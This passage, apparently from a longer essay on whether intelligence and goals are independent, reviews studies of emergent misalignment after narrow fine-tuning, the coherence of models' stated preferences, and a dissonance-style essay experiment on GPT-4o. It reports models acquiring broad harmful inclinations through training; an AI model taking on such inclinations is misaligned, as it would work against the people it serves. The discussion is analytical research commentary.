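Some of these differences may come from the method. The training adjusted only part of each model, and in Qwen3.8-27B it left unchanged most of the parts that combine information across a text. Ministral's scores on tests of ability fell by nearly 7 percentage points, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that some of the phenomenon itself reflects quirks of the data and the tests.

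Bad behaviours don't all increase together, either. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models that had the same misalignment rate on the usual eight questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.2. A single rate can therefore make it look as if a model has acquired one general bad value when it has changed in several separate ways.

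Llama-3.3-70B had an average score of 0.306 but lost less than 2 percentage points of ability. As with the models that read about AI, this fits the possibility claim, because the model acquired bad inclinations without losing much skill. Learning also didn't push every model towards good values, as it would if greater ability brought better goals. There is less support for the claim that a strange goal is no harder to instil. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn a harmful task without the broader change, but that the broad solution is more stable and efficient. With this kind of training, a very specific bad goal may be harder to instil than a general one.

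### How consistent models' preferences are

A model that chose at random would have no wants for training to change. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and each question was asked in both orders in case a model favoured whichever option came first. Researchers can use many such answers to estimate a utility for every outcome, then check whether those utilities predict choices that weren't used in the estimate.

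*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats this with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The estimated utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices that weren't used to estimate them, so the choices come close to fitting a single ranking.

According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences. This fits Taylor's argument that intelligence removes conflicts among an agent's wants without determining which wants remain. The finding is relevant to how stable preferences are, but it is weak evidence on whether intelligent agents share goals.

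Another possible explanation is that weak models may answer inconsistently because they misread the descriptions. If so, models' choices would become more coherent as they improve, even if their wants stayed the same.

A more basic criticism is that a model gives up nothing by choosing one sentence over another. If a person ranked coffee above tea in every questionnaire but would never cross the room to get it, we would doubt that she wanted it much. *AI Revealed Preferences* therefore looks at which real tasks models choose. It cites other 2026 work that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. It also reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to make them work harder and found no reliable effect.

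### Changing an attitude by writing an essay

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave GPT-4o a version of the essay test that psychologists use to study cognitive dissonance. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about a neutral topic. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin's leadership using its broad knowledge. In the second experiment, they ran this 900 times. In half of the runs, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose, but that one kind would be more useful.

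The table shows how far its ratings moved in the direction of the essay, compared with the neutral essay, in standard deviations.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Against Putin | 1.37 | 1.83 |

The essay was still part of the conversation when GPT-4o gave its ratings, so the model may simply have continued in the same tone. Lehr and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the change, but argue that it doesn't explain why choice made a difference. Differences in essay quality didn't explain the effect of choice either. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self.

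That seems too strong. In the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, reminding people that they were free to refuse had no detectable effect on their opinions. GPT-4o behaved more like the textbook account of dissonance than thousands of students did. It may have learned the pattern from text about people who defend their choices. The effects also look larger than they are when compared with human ones, because these standard deviations measure how much one model's answers vary between runs, not how much people differ.

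The experiment also did not train the model. Its parameters stayed the same, and a new conversation without the essay would start with the model's original opinions. The result shows that a model's stated opinions can be unstable within a conversation, which is a reason for caution about measuring its wants by asking it. The result provides almost no evidence about whether a final goal would last as a system became more intelligent.

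### Why entanglement in language models doesn't rule out separation

Language models learn facts and inclinations from the same text and store both in the same parameters. The writers' beliefs and motives tended to go together, so a model that learns to predict one will often learn something about the other. Training on one therefore probably affects the other at least sometimes.

Other designs could keep beliefs and wants further apart. For example, a designer could correct what a reinforcement learning program has learned about the world without changing its reward function. The possibility claim requires only one workable design for each goal, so designs that mix beliefs and wants can't refute it.

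One objection is that no one has built a highly intelligent system that keeps its goals neatly separate from its beliefs about the world, and perhaps no one can. Broad intelligence might require a system to learn both together. Current language models don't settle this, because companies build them in broadly similar ways. Researchers would have to try very different designs. If keeping goals separate made every design less capable, and the loss grew with intelligence, that would be good evidence against the claim that separation doesn't reduce capability. To refute the claim that such a system is possible, researchers would also need a reason to think that no untried design could do better.
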